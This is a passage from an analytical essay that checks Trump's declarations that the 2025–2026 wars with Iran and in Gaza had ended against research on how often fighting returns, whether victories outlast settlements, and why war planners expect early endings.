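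Sherman (2026) compiled Trump's and Hegseth's statements about the new war in *How long will the Iran war last*. Trump first told reporters to expect four to five weeks. On 7 March, a week into the war, he wrote that "we've already won". Two days later he called the war "very complete, pretty much", while the Defense Department posted that "We have Only Just Begun to Fight". At a rally in Kentucky on 11 March he said "You never like to say too early you won. We won" (also quoted in Reuters' *Trump on Iran*, 2026), and added that American forces still had to finish the job. Asked on 15 March whether he was ready to declare victory, he said no. He said Iran was "decimated", but he was "still not declaring it over".

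Some of this is less contradictory than it sounds, because Trump was separating the claim that Iran's forces were beaten from the claim that the war had ended, and he had evidence for the first. He told the Kentucky rally that American forces had knocked out 58 Iranian naval ships. Military experts whom PolitiFact consulted in April agreed that the loss of missiles, drones and launchers had substantially weakened Iran. But the number of ships sunk was a poor measure of whether Iran could still fight. It had closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil passes, and could keep it closed without much of a navy. "The only thing is the strait," Trump said on 19 March. The next day he said his forces had knocked out Iran's anti-aircraft weapons. Two weeks later Iran shot down two American military aircraft. Trump had told Fox News Radio that he would "feel it in my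 bones" when the war was over, a test that nobody else could check.

On 7 April Trump agreed to suspend attacks for two weeks in return for the opening of the strait. "Total and complete victory. 100%," he told Agence France-Presse. Later that month he said the war was "over", according to Pulse Nigeria's *President Trump declares victory, says war with Iran is over* (2026). By then the negotiations in Pakistan had failed once, and Trump had begun a naval blockade. He had said on 12 April that the sides agreed on most points but not on the nuclear one, which he said was the only one that mattered. On 20 April he told a reporter that if the ceasefire expired, "lots of bombs start going off".

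Trump extended the ceasefire with Iran, but both sides went on shooting. In the second week of June, the United States bombed Iran on two successive nights, and Iran struck at Bahrain, Kuwait and Jordan (Associated Press, *US launches new strikes on Iran, which fires back at Gulf states*, 2026). On 11 June, hours after the second round, Trump said he had a deal to end the war, though Nukta noted that nobody had finalised it. The two governments then signed a memorandum that opened 60 days of talks. The memorandum failed because they disagreed about what "opening" the Strait of Hormuz meant. The Americans understood it as free passage, while the Iranians opened one channel and attacked ships that used others. In July, as American forces struck Iran night after night, Trump declared the ceasefire "OVER". On 23 July he said the United States was "doing extremely well". Jacobson's *Fact-checking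 Trump's claims about how the Iran war is going* (2026) contrasted that remark with the crumbling truce.

Since the summer, strikes have become less frequent and the conflict has shifted to shipping, according to a timeline in Infokava's *Iran in Doha* (2026). The British navy's monitoring centre reported at least 17 attacks on ships in November. The American blockade has turned away 163 vessels. The Pentagon has recorded 23 American deaths in the region during the war, 11 of them from enemy fire (Hindustan Times, *Trump claims US hasn't 'lost a soldier in five months'*). On 1 December Trump told a briefing, "We don't think we need an agreement any longer" (CBS News, *Iran vows to break stalemate in 9-month war*). Two days later he wrote "We could end it very quickly", and on 4 December Mohsen Rezaei, Iran's top security official, replied that the strait would stay closed until the United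 States met seven conditions (CBS News, *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*). Trump can stop American strikes or lift the blockade, but he cannot decide whether Iran stops attacking ships.

### The Gaza ceasefire

Trump's first announcement about Gaza was fairly exact. In *Statement on Israel and Hamas Accepting a Peace Plan*, Trump (2025) wrote on 8 October that the two sides had accepted "the first Phase" of his plan, under which Hamas would release all its hostages and Israel would withdraw to an agreed line. He called these "first steps" towards a lasting peace. Five days later, while hostages and prisoners were being exchanged, he told the Israeli parliament that the guns were silent and the Holy Land was "finally at peace". Nobody had yet settled who would disarm Hamas, who would govern Gaza or how far Israel would withdraw.

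The Gaza truce took effect on 10 October 2025, after two years of war and more than 67,000 Palestinian deaths, and stopped most of the fighting. At the end of December the Associated Press described it as "largely holding", although Hamas complained of deadly Israeli strikes and too little aid, and Israel refused to start the second phase until it had the remains of the last hostage. By then the UN Security Council had endorsed the plan and authorised a transitional administration and an international force. Wise and Farquhar note that the resolution postponed the question of a Palestinian state until after a programme of reforms.

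Israel continued to attack Gaza almost daily and said it was targeting Hamas. Kaur's *How much shooting does it take to end a ‘ceasefire’* cites a count by the Government Media Office in Gaza of at least 3,689 Israeli violations by July 2026, or about 13 a day. The office belongs to one side of the conflict, and its total doesn't distinguish single shots from air strikes, so it is weak evidence of how deadly the truce has been. It is better evidence that attacks continued, which Israel's own account of its strikes also supports.

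### "Shooting in a more moderate manner"

Whether the Gaza truce or the April truce with Iran was still a ceasefire depends on how the word is defined. Kaur reports that the United Nations recognises no universal definition and that the parties to each conflict work out their own. A ceasefire may cover one sector or a whole war, and a dictionary of diplomacy she cites adds that the parties usually understand it to rule out moving their positions forward. Asked on 3 June 2026 what the word meant, Trump said that in the Middle East "a ceasefire is when you're shooting in a more moderate manner".

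Mona Yacoubian, who directs the Middle East programme at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told Kaur that this was accurate, since the two sides were attacking each other less intensely than in the first weeks of the war. She had already begun calling the 2024 truce in Lebanon a "less fire". Nearly 600 people were killed there within weeks of a later truce, which the United States brokered in April 2026, according to the Norwegian Refugee Council. Yacoubian sees some use in the loose definition, because negotiators who refuse to declare a truce over can keep talking. But she also thinks that using the word when the firing hasn't stopped suggests acceptance of the violence and eventually makes the word meaningless.

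A more basic problem is that the loose definition makes it impossible to tell from observation whether a ceasefire has ended, since even nightly air strikes need not end it. The April truce with Iran, for example, ended when Trump said it had.

### How many of the endings held?

Only the five conflicts with fighting in 2025 can test Trump's claim to have ended wars. By a strict criterion, a war ended only if there was no organised fighting after Trump said it was over. Only the India and Pakistan conflict meets this criterion, based on reports up to spring 2026, which makes one in five. A looser criterion requires only that full-scale war did not return. Gaza also meets that one, at least up to July 2026, which makes two in five. Congo still fails because its war never paused, and Cambodia and Thailand fail because full-scale fighting resumed in December 2025. Cambodia and Thailand's later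 ceasefire had held for more than eleven months by December 2026, so counting the wars that were quiet at that point, regardless of any fighting in between, would give three.

Including the three pairs that weren't fighting raises the strict score to four in eight, but that credits Trump with ending wars that did not exist when he intervened. Armenia and Azerbaijan have the strongest case for being included, since they had a long record of war and a real risk of another one. By Trump's own standard of August 2025, under which ceasefires don't count, none of the other five conflicts passes, since the one truce that has held throughout was only a ceasefire.

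Israel and Iran did stop fighting in June 2025, so the war of 2026 disproved only the stronger claim that their conflict was settled. That forecast failed because Israel and the United States chose to attack Iran, and Trump, who had announced the end of the conflict, took part in that decision.

### The administration's case and its critics'

The administration defends Trump's claim by citing what the parties have said. President Aliyev of Azerbaijan called Trump's work "a miracle", and Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, said the breakthrough "would simply not have been possible" without him. A White House official told CBS News (2025) that there had been "more progress towards peace than ever before". Independent analysts also give him credit. Evelyn Farkas, director of the McCain Institute at Arizona State University, said the war of June 2025 had no real end in sight until Trump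 gave both sides an ultimatum.

There is also a good argument for announcing an ending before it is secure. Once a president has publicly declared a truce, whichever side fires next appears to have broken it and risks his anger. In June 2025 Iran's foreign minister at first denied that there was a ceasefire agreement, but Iran stopped firing soon afterwards. When Israel then prepared a large retaliatory strike, Trump publicly told it to bring its pilots home, and Israel scaled back the strike. The Christian Post's *How Trump ended 8 wars in 8 months* makes a similar case about Cambodia and Thailand, where a threat to suspend trade privileges came before the July ceasefire. Ken Lohatepanont, a political analyst, agrees that the threat probably brought both sides to the table.

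In that case, though, the trade threat seems to have mattered more than the announcement. The same two countries signed again in October, with far more ceremony, and were at war within six weeks. The effect is also short-term, so it can explain why people stop shooting but gives little reason to expect them to hold off a year later.

Critics reply that Trump described pauses in fighting as peace. DW called the practice "rescheduling battles". Wise and Farquhar found that all five agreements between Thailand and Cambodia in 2025 dealt with ceasefires, and that none included a framework for settling who owns the disputed land. They classify the declaration by Armenia and Azerbaijan as an agreement about the process of future talks. They also stress that Qatar, Egypt, Turkey and Malaysia did much of the mediating. Amoday (2026), in *Declare first, verify later*, finds the same practice in Trump's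 first term. In October 2020 the US government announced a humanitarian truce between Armenia and Azerbaijan, and within hours each country accused the other of breaking it.

Both cases can be right because they concern different claims. Pressure from Washington probably shortened at least two rounds of fighting in 2025, between Israel and Iran and between Cambodia and Thailand, which saved lives. But the White House claimed to have ended eight wars, and a single counterexample refutes that. If it had claimed instead that eight of its interventions helped to calm a conflict, critics would have had to argue about five or six of them.

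Five cases are almost no evidence of how often such announcements fail in general. Even if they were a random sample, one success in five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 72%. They aren't a random sample, because Trump chose them, presumably because he thought they had gone well, which should have tilted the list towards success. They also overlap, since Israel is a party to two of them. There is no comparison group of similar wars that nobody declared over, so the list can't show whether his announcements made a return to fighting more or less likely.

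## How often does fighting return after a war has ended?

Five wars are far too few to give a base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurs in a whole class of cases. Researchers have studied recurrence, the return of fighting after a period of inactivity, in much larger samples of up to several hundred endings since 1946. Their estimates of how often it happens range from about a quarter of cases to well over half, mainly because they define endings and recurrence differently and track cases for different lengths of time.

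### How the Uppsala data code an ending

Much of this research relies on the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish project that tracks violent incidents between warring sides. The *UCDP Conflict Termination Dataset Codebook* (Kreutz, 2021) defines an armed conflict as a dispute over government or territory in which fighting between two parties, at least one of them a government, causes at least 25 battle deaths in a calendar year. An episode of conflict continues as long as every year meets that threshold, and ends when a year passes with fewer than 25 deaths. If deaths later reach 25 in a year again, a new episode begins.

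The coders then give each ending one of six outcomes, looking only at the last active year and the first inactive one. In a peace agreement, the main parties settle or regulate all or a central part of the dispute. A ceasefire stops the fighting without addressing the dispute. Victory, which has separate codes for governments and rebels, requires one side to comprehensively defeat or eliminate the other. A fifth code applies when a party ceases to exist, for instance because several rebel groups merge.

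The remaining code is "low activity", for conflicts that continue but kill fewer than 25 people a year. The Algerian rebel group GIA has this code for 2003. It carried out occasional attacks in 2004 and 2005, and by 2010 its remaining members had joined another group that was still fighting the government. These later events don't affect the code because they happened outside the two-year window.

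Conflicts most often end through low activity, without a victory, peace agreement or ceasefire. In a 2015 briefing paper for IDOS, a German development research institute, Kreutz counted 357 endings of civil wars between 1946 and 2012. Governments or rebels won 124 of them, 42 ended with a peace agreement and 45 with a ceasefire. The other 146, or 41 per cent, had no clear outcome. *How and when armed conflicts end* (Kreutz 2010) found the same pattern in wars between states.

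A conflict can fade out because the army has nearly won, or because the rebels are reorganising, exploring talks or fighting one another, and the annual death toll can look the same in each case. Some of these endings also result from the death threshold. A conflict that kills 30 people one year, 20 the next and 30 the year after is recorded as ending and recurring, though neither side may have changed what it was doing. Unsurprisingly, these endings are the least stable. Only 31 per cent of them led to ten years of peace, compared with 43 per cent of all endings in the IDOS paper.

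### From a quarter to more than half

The 43 per cent figure means that 57 per cent of civil wars started again within a decade. Two policy briefs from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) give similar figures, but they measure different things.

*Conflict Recurrence* (Gates, Nygård and Trappeniers, 2016) reports that of 259 armed conflicts in the Uppsala data, "159 recurred and 100 involved a new group or incompatibility". The two numbers add up to 259, so they probably divide the conflicts into recurrences (61 per cent) and new conflicts. But the sentence could also mean that 100 of the 159 recurrences involved a new group or issue.

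*How Should We Understand Patterns of Recurring Conflict?* (Jarland, Nygård and colleagues, 2020) found that about half of all conflict episodes had recurred, but only about 35 per cent of pairs of belligerents had fought each other again. It used a new database covering 1989 to 2018, with 347 conflict episodes and 627 episodes between particular pairs. PRIO (2020) explains that it dropped the threshold of 25 deaths and required at least one full calendar year without any violent event before a conflict counted as over. A conflict that dips to 20 deaths therefore no longer counts as over, which removes some spurious relapses, but a single violent incident after a quiet year now counts as a relapse.

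The half and the 35 per cent differ because a conflict can recur with different people fighting it. The Uppsala coders treat all fighting over control of a country's government as one conflict, so a rebellion by a new movement counts as a recurrence of the old war. Quinn and Hauenstein (2023), in *Global Termination and Recurrence Macro Trends*, found that new groups caused 71 per cent of the recurrences that followed government victories and about 59 per cent of those that followed peace accords. A president who announced the defeat of a particular rebel army may therefore still be right after the country has gone back to war, whereas announcing that the country was at peace implied a forecast that turned out to be wrong.

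Quinn and Hauenstein also found that, compared with 1990–2009, the rate at which civil wars end has fallen by 25 per cent since 2010, and the rate at which they recur has risen by 44 per cent. Base rates from older wars therefore probably understate the risk that a war ending now will recur.

*Patterns of Armed Conflict Recurrence among Peace Agreement Signatories* (Quinn and Sharif, 2022), a brief from the Kroc Institute at the University of Notre Dame, reports the most encouraging figure, that three out of four comprehensive peace agreements kept the peace between the parties that signed them. In most of the other cases, peace returned within a year. The sample is favourable because it includes only wars whose parties managed to negotiate a comprehensive settlement, and the figure excludes violence by anyone who didn't sign. An agreement like the one between Congo and Rwanda, which left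 out the main rebel group, could do well on this measure while the war went on.

After wars over control of the central government, fighting between signatories most often returned in the first year, usually because of a government faction. After wars over territory, it most often returned after more than five years, usually because of a rebel faction. Five years without fighting are therefore weaker evidence of lasting peace after a war over territory than after a war over the central government.

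Another common statistic is the share of wars that are relapses. In *How Can Sustainable Peace Be Achieved?*, an interview from the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, the political scientist Thorsten Gromes says that about half of the armed conflicts in 2024 were recurring ones. It doesn't follow that a country coming out of war has a 50 per cent chance of going back, because a few countries can account for many of the relapses. Suppose that twenty countries have civil wars, and that fifteen of them fight one war each while the other five fight four each. Of the 35 wars, 15 (43 per cent) are relapses, yet three-quarters of the countries never relapsed. Quinn and Hauenstein found recurrence increasingly concentrated in a small group of countries, as in this example. This kind of statistic also has no time limit, so a war that returns after thirty years counts as much as one that returns after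 two.

### The history of the 50 per cent figure

The best-known figure in this field is that a country emerging from civil war has a 50 per cent chance of returning to it within five years. Suhrke and Samset (2007), in *What's in a Figure?*, traced it to a 2002 article by the economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler. Supporters of stronger international peacebuilding in the UN system later took up the figure, as the United Nations was preparing to set up a Peacebuilding Commission to help countries avoid a return to war. In April 2005, Secretary-General Kofi Annan used it to argue for the commission, writing in the United Nations' *Explanatory Note of the Secretary General* (2005) that roughly half of all countries coming out of war "lapse back into violence within five years".

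The number soon began to change as people repeated it. In November 2005, the peacebuilding organisation Saferworld (2005) wrote that countries with recent civil violence were "nearly 50 percent more likely" to slip back within five years. That is a much weaker claim, because a 10 per cent risk that rises by half is still only 15 per cent.

Collier and Hoeffler, now working with Måns Söderbom, then revised the estimate down. A 2006 draft put the risk at 20.6 per cent in the first four years after a war. Two months later, *Post-Conflict Risks* (Collier, Hoeffler and Söderbom 2006) raised it to 23 per cent. Annan had used the old figure before this revision, so he can't be blamed for ignoring the new one. Suhrke and Samset were troubled that the new figure attracted little comment, although a lower risk would point towards less intrusive peacebuilding.

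People continued to cite the figure of half, but sometimes for other countries and periods. In January 2011, the commission's outgoing chairman, the German ambassador Peter Wittig, said that half of the countries with a peacekeeping operation had relapsed within ten years of its departure (UN News, 2011). Palik (2025) still repeated the original version in *Costly Concessions*, writing that research shows half of civil wars recur within five years.

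#### What 23 per cent in four years implies

The old and new estimates cover different periods, so comparing them requires converting them to the same period. If 77 per cent of countries are still at peace after four years, and the risk is the same every year, the share that stays at peace each year is the fourth root of 0.77, or about 0.937. That is a risk of about 6.3 per cent a year. At that rate, 28 per cent of countries would return to fighting within five years and 48 per cent within ten. On the same assumption, the original estimate of 50 per cent in five years would mean a risk of about 13 per cent a year and 75 per cent in ten.

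If the risk is constant, the revised figure implies that about half of countries relapse within ten years. But the risk may fall over time. Collier and colleagues estimated that countries that stayed at peace for the first four years had a 17 per cent risk over the next six. Combined with the 23 per cent risk over the first four years, this gives a risk of about 36 per cent for the whole decade (1 − 0.77 × 0.83), a little below the 40 per cent of their 68 cases that returned to war in that time. Because the second period is longer, the risk per year falls by about half, from 6.3 to 3.1 per cent. Collier and colleagues stressed that no part of the decade was safe, because the decline was not statistically significant. But in a sample of 68, even a real halving could easily fail a significance test.

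Suhrke and Samset did a simpler check using the data that Collier's team had used for 1960 to 1999, and found 49 countries with a civil war. In 13, or about 26 per cent, a second war began within five years. In another 12 it began later, as in Algeria, which had no civil war from 1962 to 1991. The other 24 had no second war.

| Source | Starting point | Share that relapsed | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
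| IDOS | a civil war falls below 25 battle deaths a year | 57% | ten years |
| Jarland and colleagues | a calendar year with no violent event | about half of conflict episodes, nearly 35% of pairs of belligerents | any time in 1989–2018 |
| Collier and colleagues | the end of a war with at least 1,000 battle deaths | 23%, then 40% | four years, then ten |
| Suhrke and Samset | the end of a country's first civil war since 1960 | 26% | five years |
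| Quinn and Sharif | a comprehensive peace agreement | about a quarter, counting signatories only | no fixed limit |

It is fair to say that fighting returns within ten years after about half of civil wars, although the rate is lower for larger wars. An estimate of half within five years is too high for large wars. It is unproven for smaller conflicts, because a ten-year rate of 57 per cent would mean about 34 per cent in five years if the risk were constant, and more if the risk were highest in the early years.

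An average like this is only a starting point for judging a particular war, and researchers disagree about how to adjust it. Collier and colleagues found that richer countries relapse less often and that elections have no systematic effect. George Willcoxon, a political scientist at the United Nations, examined 109 post-war periods since 1970 and found no link with income per person, but a 56 per cent lower risk of relapse in countries that had held a national election in the previous five years (*Why do countries relapse into war?*, Good Authority, 2017). Both studies found that UN peacekeeping reduces the risk.

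### Do victories last longer than settlements?

In 1999 the strategist Edward Luttwak urged outsiders to "give war a chance". He argued that decisive victory and exhaustion both bring lasting peace, and that intervention prevents them. The political scientist Robert Harrison Wagner had suggested that peace lasts after a victory because the defeated side has little capacity left to start again. If they are right, an announced victory deserves more trust than an announced deal.

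The best-known evidence on their side is Monica Duffy Toft's 2010 article *Ending Civil Wars*, which covers civil wars since 1940 with an average of at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. Fighting returned after 12 per cent of victories (10 of 81), 22 per cent of negotiated settlements (5 of 23) and 31 per cent of ceasefires or stalemates (4 of 13). Rebel victories were the most durable, with 6 per cent relapsing, compared with 17 per cent of government victories. Toft's rates are much lower than those in the table partly because she treated a war as ended only after five years without violence, which should exclude quick relapses. She doesn't seem to have applied this rule strictly, since one of her five failed settlements is Angola, where no agreement before 2002 lasted five years.

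In these figures, only five wars resumed after a settlement. If one of the five had stayed at peace, the rate for settlements would have been 17 per cent, the same as for government victories. On the raw counts, chance could easily produce the gap between victories and settlements. Toft got a stronger result from a statistical model that controlled for death rates, ethnic or religious divisions and whether the war was about territory: a settlement raised the probability of recurrence by 27 percentage points relative to other endings.

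Kreutz's figures also favour victory, but he argues that the comparison misleads because the wars were so different. In the IDOS paper, 61 per cent of victories led to ten years of peace, compared with 48 per cent of agreements and 47 per cent of ceasefires. Victories came after about six months of fighting on average, and many of these conflicts were coup attempts. Wars that ended in agreements had lasted almost five years and left more destruction, more refugees and more people organised to fight. Only nine victories came in wars that had lasted five years or longer. Toft also tested for duration and found that it didn't change her results, but her threshold had already excluded most small, short conflicts. The two also disagree about which side's victory carries the lower risk of renewed fighting. Kreutz's 2010 article found that it was the government's, though he warned that results in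 this field are sensitive to how researchers code the endings.

Gromes and Florian Ranft studied all 48 civil wars that ended between 1990 and 2009 and had killed at least 1,000 people, following each until it restarted or until the end of 2012. They left out the Cold War because most wars then ended in victory and most later ones in agreements, so pooling the two periods risks mistaking a difference between eras for a difference between outcomes. They ran the analysis twice, once with Uppsala's outcome codes and once with the prevailing view in studies of each war. Gromes (2022) reports that, compared with ceasefires and low activity, victories reduced the risk of relapse by 42 to 93 per cent, depending on the model, and peace agreements by 77 to 94 per cent. Agreements reduced it slightly more than victories in most models.

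They then tested the reasons people give for trusting victories. Relapse was many times more likely when both sides kept their own armed forces, which supports Wagner's mechanism. But keeping separate forces was not significantly more common after agreements than after victories. Peace was also more likely to last under effective governments, but victors governed no more effectively than coalitions formed by agreement. Some scholars expect victories to deter other groups from rebelling. In these 48 cases, however, new wars with previously uninvolved groups followed several victories and no agreements. Quinn and Hauenstein did find new groups fighting after peace accords, but they counted much smaller conflicts.

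More recent work supports Luttwak even less. Gromes's *Sustaining Peace After Civil War* (2025) concludes that victories and agreements are equally effective at preserving peace. *Bargaining Theory, Civil War Outcomes, and War Recurrence*, a review of statistical tests, finds that a growing number of them cast doubt on the advantage of victory. The question is still open, and *Beyond Victory and Peace*, a paper for an April 2026 conference, re-examined it using finer categories of outcome.

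Someone judging an announcement will learn more by comparing wars that had a decisive ending of either kind with wars that merely faded out. Kreutz and Gromes agree that peace is least stable after wars that faded out. Ceasefires held about as well as agreements in Kreutz's data, but clearly worse in Gromes's. Gromes thinks that conflicts ending in a bare ceasefire were often hard to settle anyway. Such ceasefires also attract fewer peacekeepers and less aid, because outsiders have less confidence that they will last.

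### Declared endings and coded endings

All of these studies begin with endings that researchers identified afterwards, once they could see that the fighting had stopped or the parties had settled. The Uppsala coders record an ending only if the next twelve months are quiet, and a leader who announces the end of a war doesn't yet know whether they will be. Abiy's announcement about Tigray in November 2020 can't count as a failed ending in their data, because the war continued. The declarations that fail fastest are therefore left out of the sample, so recurrence rates probably understate how often declarations fail.

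There is also a bias in the other direction. Many of the 146 endings without a clear outcome probably had no announcement, and those endings relapse most often, so removing them would lower the recurrence rate. The first bias seems likely to be larger, though the recurrence data don't show by how much, because fighting can resume right after a declaration, whereas a war is coded as ended only after a quiet year.

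Signed agreements give a rough idea of how much the rate of renewed fighting could depend on what counts as an ending. Quinn and Hauenstein follow the usual rule and count an agreement as an ending only if the fighting stopped for a year. They contrast this with the Political Agreements in Internal Conflicts (PAIC) dataset, which includes hundreds of agreements whether or not they stopped the fighting. The conflict continued or recurred after 72 per cent of these, compared with about 25 per cent of the comprehensive agreements in the Kroc brief. Much of the difference must come from the kinds of agreement included, because a long peace process can produce many partial deals before one holds. *How to Prevent Civil War Recurrence*, a 2026 book, follows fourteen such processes, many of which relapsed several times before large-scale violence ended. PAIC also covers only negotiated agreements,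 so it leaves out declarations of victory made by one side alone, such as a president's.

A direct study would start from a list of wars, since a list of remembered declarations would consist mostly of famous failures. For every conflict in the Uppsala data since 1989, researchers would search speeches, official statements and news reports in the relevant languages for claims by either side that the war was over or won. They would record each claim's date and exact words, whether it was a report, a forecast or a decision, and what it specified about territory and duration. These researchers should not know how the war turned out, because hindsight would affect how they read ambiguous sentences. Other researchers would then use Uppsala's records of individual incidents to count deaths in the month, year and five years after each claim.

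A study of victory declarations would separate two things that recurrence rates combine: how often the fighting had not stopped when someone said it had, and how often it stopped and later resumed. About a hundred declarations would be enough to estimate either share to within ten percentage points. They would have to come from different wars, because six declarations by one leader in the same war are closer to one observation than to six. The study would also need comparable moments, such as the fall of a capital, from wars in which nobody made an announcement. Without them, it could not show whether the public learns anything from a declaration beyond what it could learn from events on the battlefield. The same search would also reveal late declarations, by finding wars in which deaths had stayed below the threshold for years before anyone announced the end.

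## Why do war planners expect the end too soon?

Some early announcements of victory begin as forecasts. Planners estimate how long an enemy can hold out, and leaders who believe the estimate expect the war to end around then. There are two main explanations for why such estimates are too short. Psychologists and many historians blame mistakes in how planners think. Bargaining theorists reply that a war can outlast both sides' expectations even if everyone reasons well, because each side hides its strength and neither can trust the other's promises. Better forecasting methods can correct mistakes in reasoning, but they can't supply facts that the enemy is hiding.

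### Plans that stop at the decisive battle

In *Every War Must End* (1971), the American strategist Fred Iklé, later a senior defence official under President Reagan, described how badly governments prepare to end the wars they start. Bryen's *There is No New Thing Under the Sun* (2019) takes the book's main lesson to be that starting a war is much easier than ending one successfully. Arms Control Wonk's *Every War Must End* (2013) summarises Iklé's view that leaders who choose war need both a military and a diplomatic strategy for ending it on good terms.

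A plan that covers only the defeat of the enemy's army leaves out how to get from defeat to peace. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Wars End*, Gideon Rose blames this gap on a division of labour in which soldiers run the war and politicians handle the peace. The division can seem to work while each side is trying to win on the battlefield, but the neglected political questions return once the outcome becomes clear. General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq, embraced this division. Micciche (2026), a US Army strategist, quotes him as telling policymakers, "You pay attention to the day after, I'll pay attention to the day of."

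Strachan traces the habit to Waterloo. After 1815, European officers saw the wars with France as a series of campaigns, each ending in a decisive battle, rather than as 23 years of mutual exhaustion. Clausewitz had thought that victory in battle gave only an advantage, which the winner then had to exploit by pursuing the beaten army, but many of his nineteenth-century readers treated the battle itself as decisive. Earlier wars should have made them doubt this. Marlborough won at Blenheim in 1704, and the war went on for another nine years. Frederick the Great's victory at Leuthen in 1757 saved Prussia, but peace came only in 1763.

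The battle of Sedan shows what such a plan leaves out. On 2 September 1870 Napoleon III surrendered there to the Prussians and their German allies, along with an army of about 100,000 men. France had lost its main army and its ruler had given up, but the war continued. Strachan argues that government, army and people must each accept defeat, and at Sedan only the emperor and his army had. The defeat led republicans in Paris to depose Napoleon two days later, which removed the one French government that was ready to stop fighting. The government they formed refused to give up any territory and raised new armies in the provinces, while irregular fighters attacked German supply lines much as Spaniards had attacked French ones sixty years before. Paris held out under siege until late January 1871, almost five months after Sedan.

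Even greater losses may not be enough. The Soviet Union lost three million men between June and December 1941 and kept fighting.

Some plans for a quick victory do succeed, though. Strachan himself names the Prussian wars of 1866 and 1870, the Falklands in 1982 and Kosovo in 1999 as short wars that gave the victors what they wanted. His inclusion of 1870 suggests that Sedan was a good guide to who would win, even though it was a poor guide to when the war would end. He says that apparently decisive battles have far more often led to further campaigns, but he gives no count, so the evidence that planners rely too much on battle consists mostly of examples.

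### The planning fallacy

Even planners who think beyond the battle can underestimate how long everything will take. In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) gave the name "planning fallacy" to the common tendency to underestimate how long a project will take, even when people know that their earlier projects ran late.

The two psychologists distinguished an internal and an external approach to forecasting, now usually called the inside and outside views. A planner who takes the inside view estimates how long the steps of the particular project should take, while one who takes the outside view asks how long similar projects have usually taken. The inside view tends to give short estimates because a plan can go wrong in many ways, each unlikely. If each of ten independent problems has a 5 per cent chance of delaying a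 campaign, the chance of at least one delay is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. They wrote that adding some spare time rarely corrects the error, because people stay too close to their first estimate.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their final-year theses. On average, the students estimated 34 days and took 56, not counting four who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Only 30 per cent finished by the date they had predicted. They had also predicted a date in case everything went as badly as it could, and fewer than half met even that one. Students who expected to take longer generally did, so the estimates were still of some use.

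In another experiment, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. On average, 71 per cent of their thoughts were about how they would do the work, 3 per cent about what might go wrong, and 7 per cent about past assignments. When Buehler and colleagues asked about earlier delays, the students tended to give temporary and specific reasons for their own delays and more lasting reasons for their friends'. A general staff can dismiss an earlier long war in the same way, by blaming its length on that war's commanders or terrain.

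The most useful experiment for planners tested a remedy. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a computer assignment that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. One group predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished. A third group did the same, then described how this assignment could take as long as usual.

| Group | Predicted | Actual | Finished on time | Average size of error |
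|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 5.5 days | 6.8 days | 29% | 1.8 days |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 days | 6.3 days | 38% | 2.0 days |
| Connected them to this one | 7.0 days | 7.0 days | 60% | 1.9 days |

Remembering the past did little by itself to reduce the bias. Connecting it to the present task removed the bias, but individual predictions were as far off as before, with some now too short and others too long. A staff that used this method might stop expecting every war to be short, but still be no better at predicting which ones would be.

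*Backward planning*, a later study, notes that researchers have found the same underestimation in a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks. War differs from these tasks because an opponent is trying to make the plan fail. The bias also seems to affect mainly people who are predicting their own work. In the last of the 1994 experiments, observers overestimated how long other students would take to finish. On that basis, outsiders should have been less hopeful than Moscow about a quick Russian victory in Ukraine in 2022. But *The War Puzzle Revisited* (2023), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that many outside observers also expected one.

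The outside view is also harder to apply to war than to theses. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that some problems have little relevant past experience to draw on, and that a forecaster often has to choose between several classes of similar cases. In the civil wars Kreutz studied, for example, victories came much sooner than peace agreements, so a planner would need to know how a war would end before choosing the right comparison.

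### Confidence after the decision

Neither of these mechanisms explains why confidence should increase as a war approaches. *The Rubicon Theory of War*, by Johnson and Tierney (2011), argues that confidence rose before many wars, although being closer to a war doesn't improve anyone's chance of winning it. They named the theory after the river that Julius Caesar crossed in 49 BC, when he brought his army into Italy and made war with Rome inevitable.

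According to the theory, people who are still choosing between options weigh costs and risks fairly evenly. Once they have decided and turn to carrying out the choice, they pay less attention to unwelcome information and overestimate both their skill and their control over events. The idea comes from psychological experiments. In 1989 Peter Gollwitzer and Ronald Kinney had people press a button and judge how much this controlled a light that came on regardless. Those who had just been planning how to carry out a personal project overestimated their control more than those who had been weighing an undecided question.

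Johnson and Tierney's main historical case is 1914. In *Crossing the Rubicon* (2011), their summary for policymakers, they write that many leaders became more confident of winning once they believed war was near. Austria-Hungary, France, Germany and Russia all launched ambitious offensives and failed to prepare for a long struggle. But the French and German plans for those offensives were drawn up before the July crisis, so a change of mindset that month could explain why leaders didn't reconsider the plans, but not why planners chose them.

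The historical evidence has two further weaknesses. Confidence may cause the decision to go to war rather than result from it. Also, leaders who lose confidence during a crisis are more likely to back down, so a study of wars will mostly leave them out. The experiments avoid both problems because the researchers decided who did the planning, but the participants were judging a light rather than an enemy army.

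Johnson and Tierney accept that overconfidence can also help leaders work harder and persist through setbacks, which might improve their chance of winning. *Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) used a computer simulation to show that overconfidence in war can be an advantage, even though it makes wars more frequent and more costly. Even if this is true of real states, a leader whose overconfidence helps him win can still misjudge when he will win.

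Johnson and Tierney recommend making war plans well before anyone is committed to fighting. They suggest that the Iraq war might have cost less if the United States had used General Anthony Zinni's 1999 plan, which called for 400,000 troops. Nobody can test that suggestion, but researchers could look for the effect in other wars by comparing early plans with later ones.

### Body counts and other proxy measures

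Once a war is under way, planners can replace their first guess with data. They often rely on a proxy measure, something easy to count that stands in for what matters. On 6 January 1915 Sir Charles Callwell, the British army's Director of Military Operations, estimated that Germany was losing twice as many men as the Allies because it was fighting on two fronts. According to Strachan, he concluded that Germany could not keep its army at its current strength for more than six months. Lord Kitchener, the war secretary, told the war council that Germany would be exhausted by early 1917. In March 1918 the Germans were still strong enough to launch a major offensive on the Somme.

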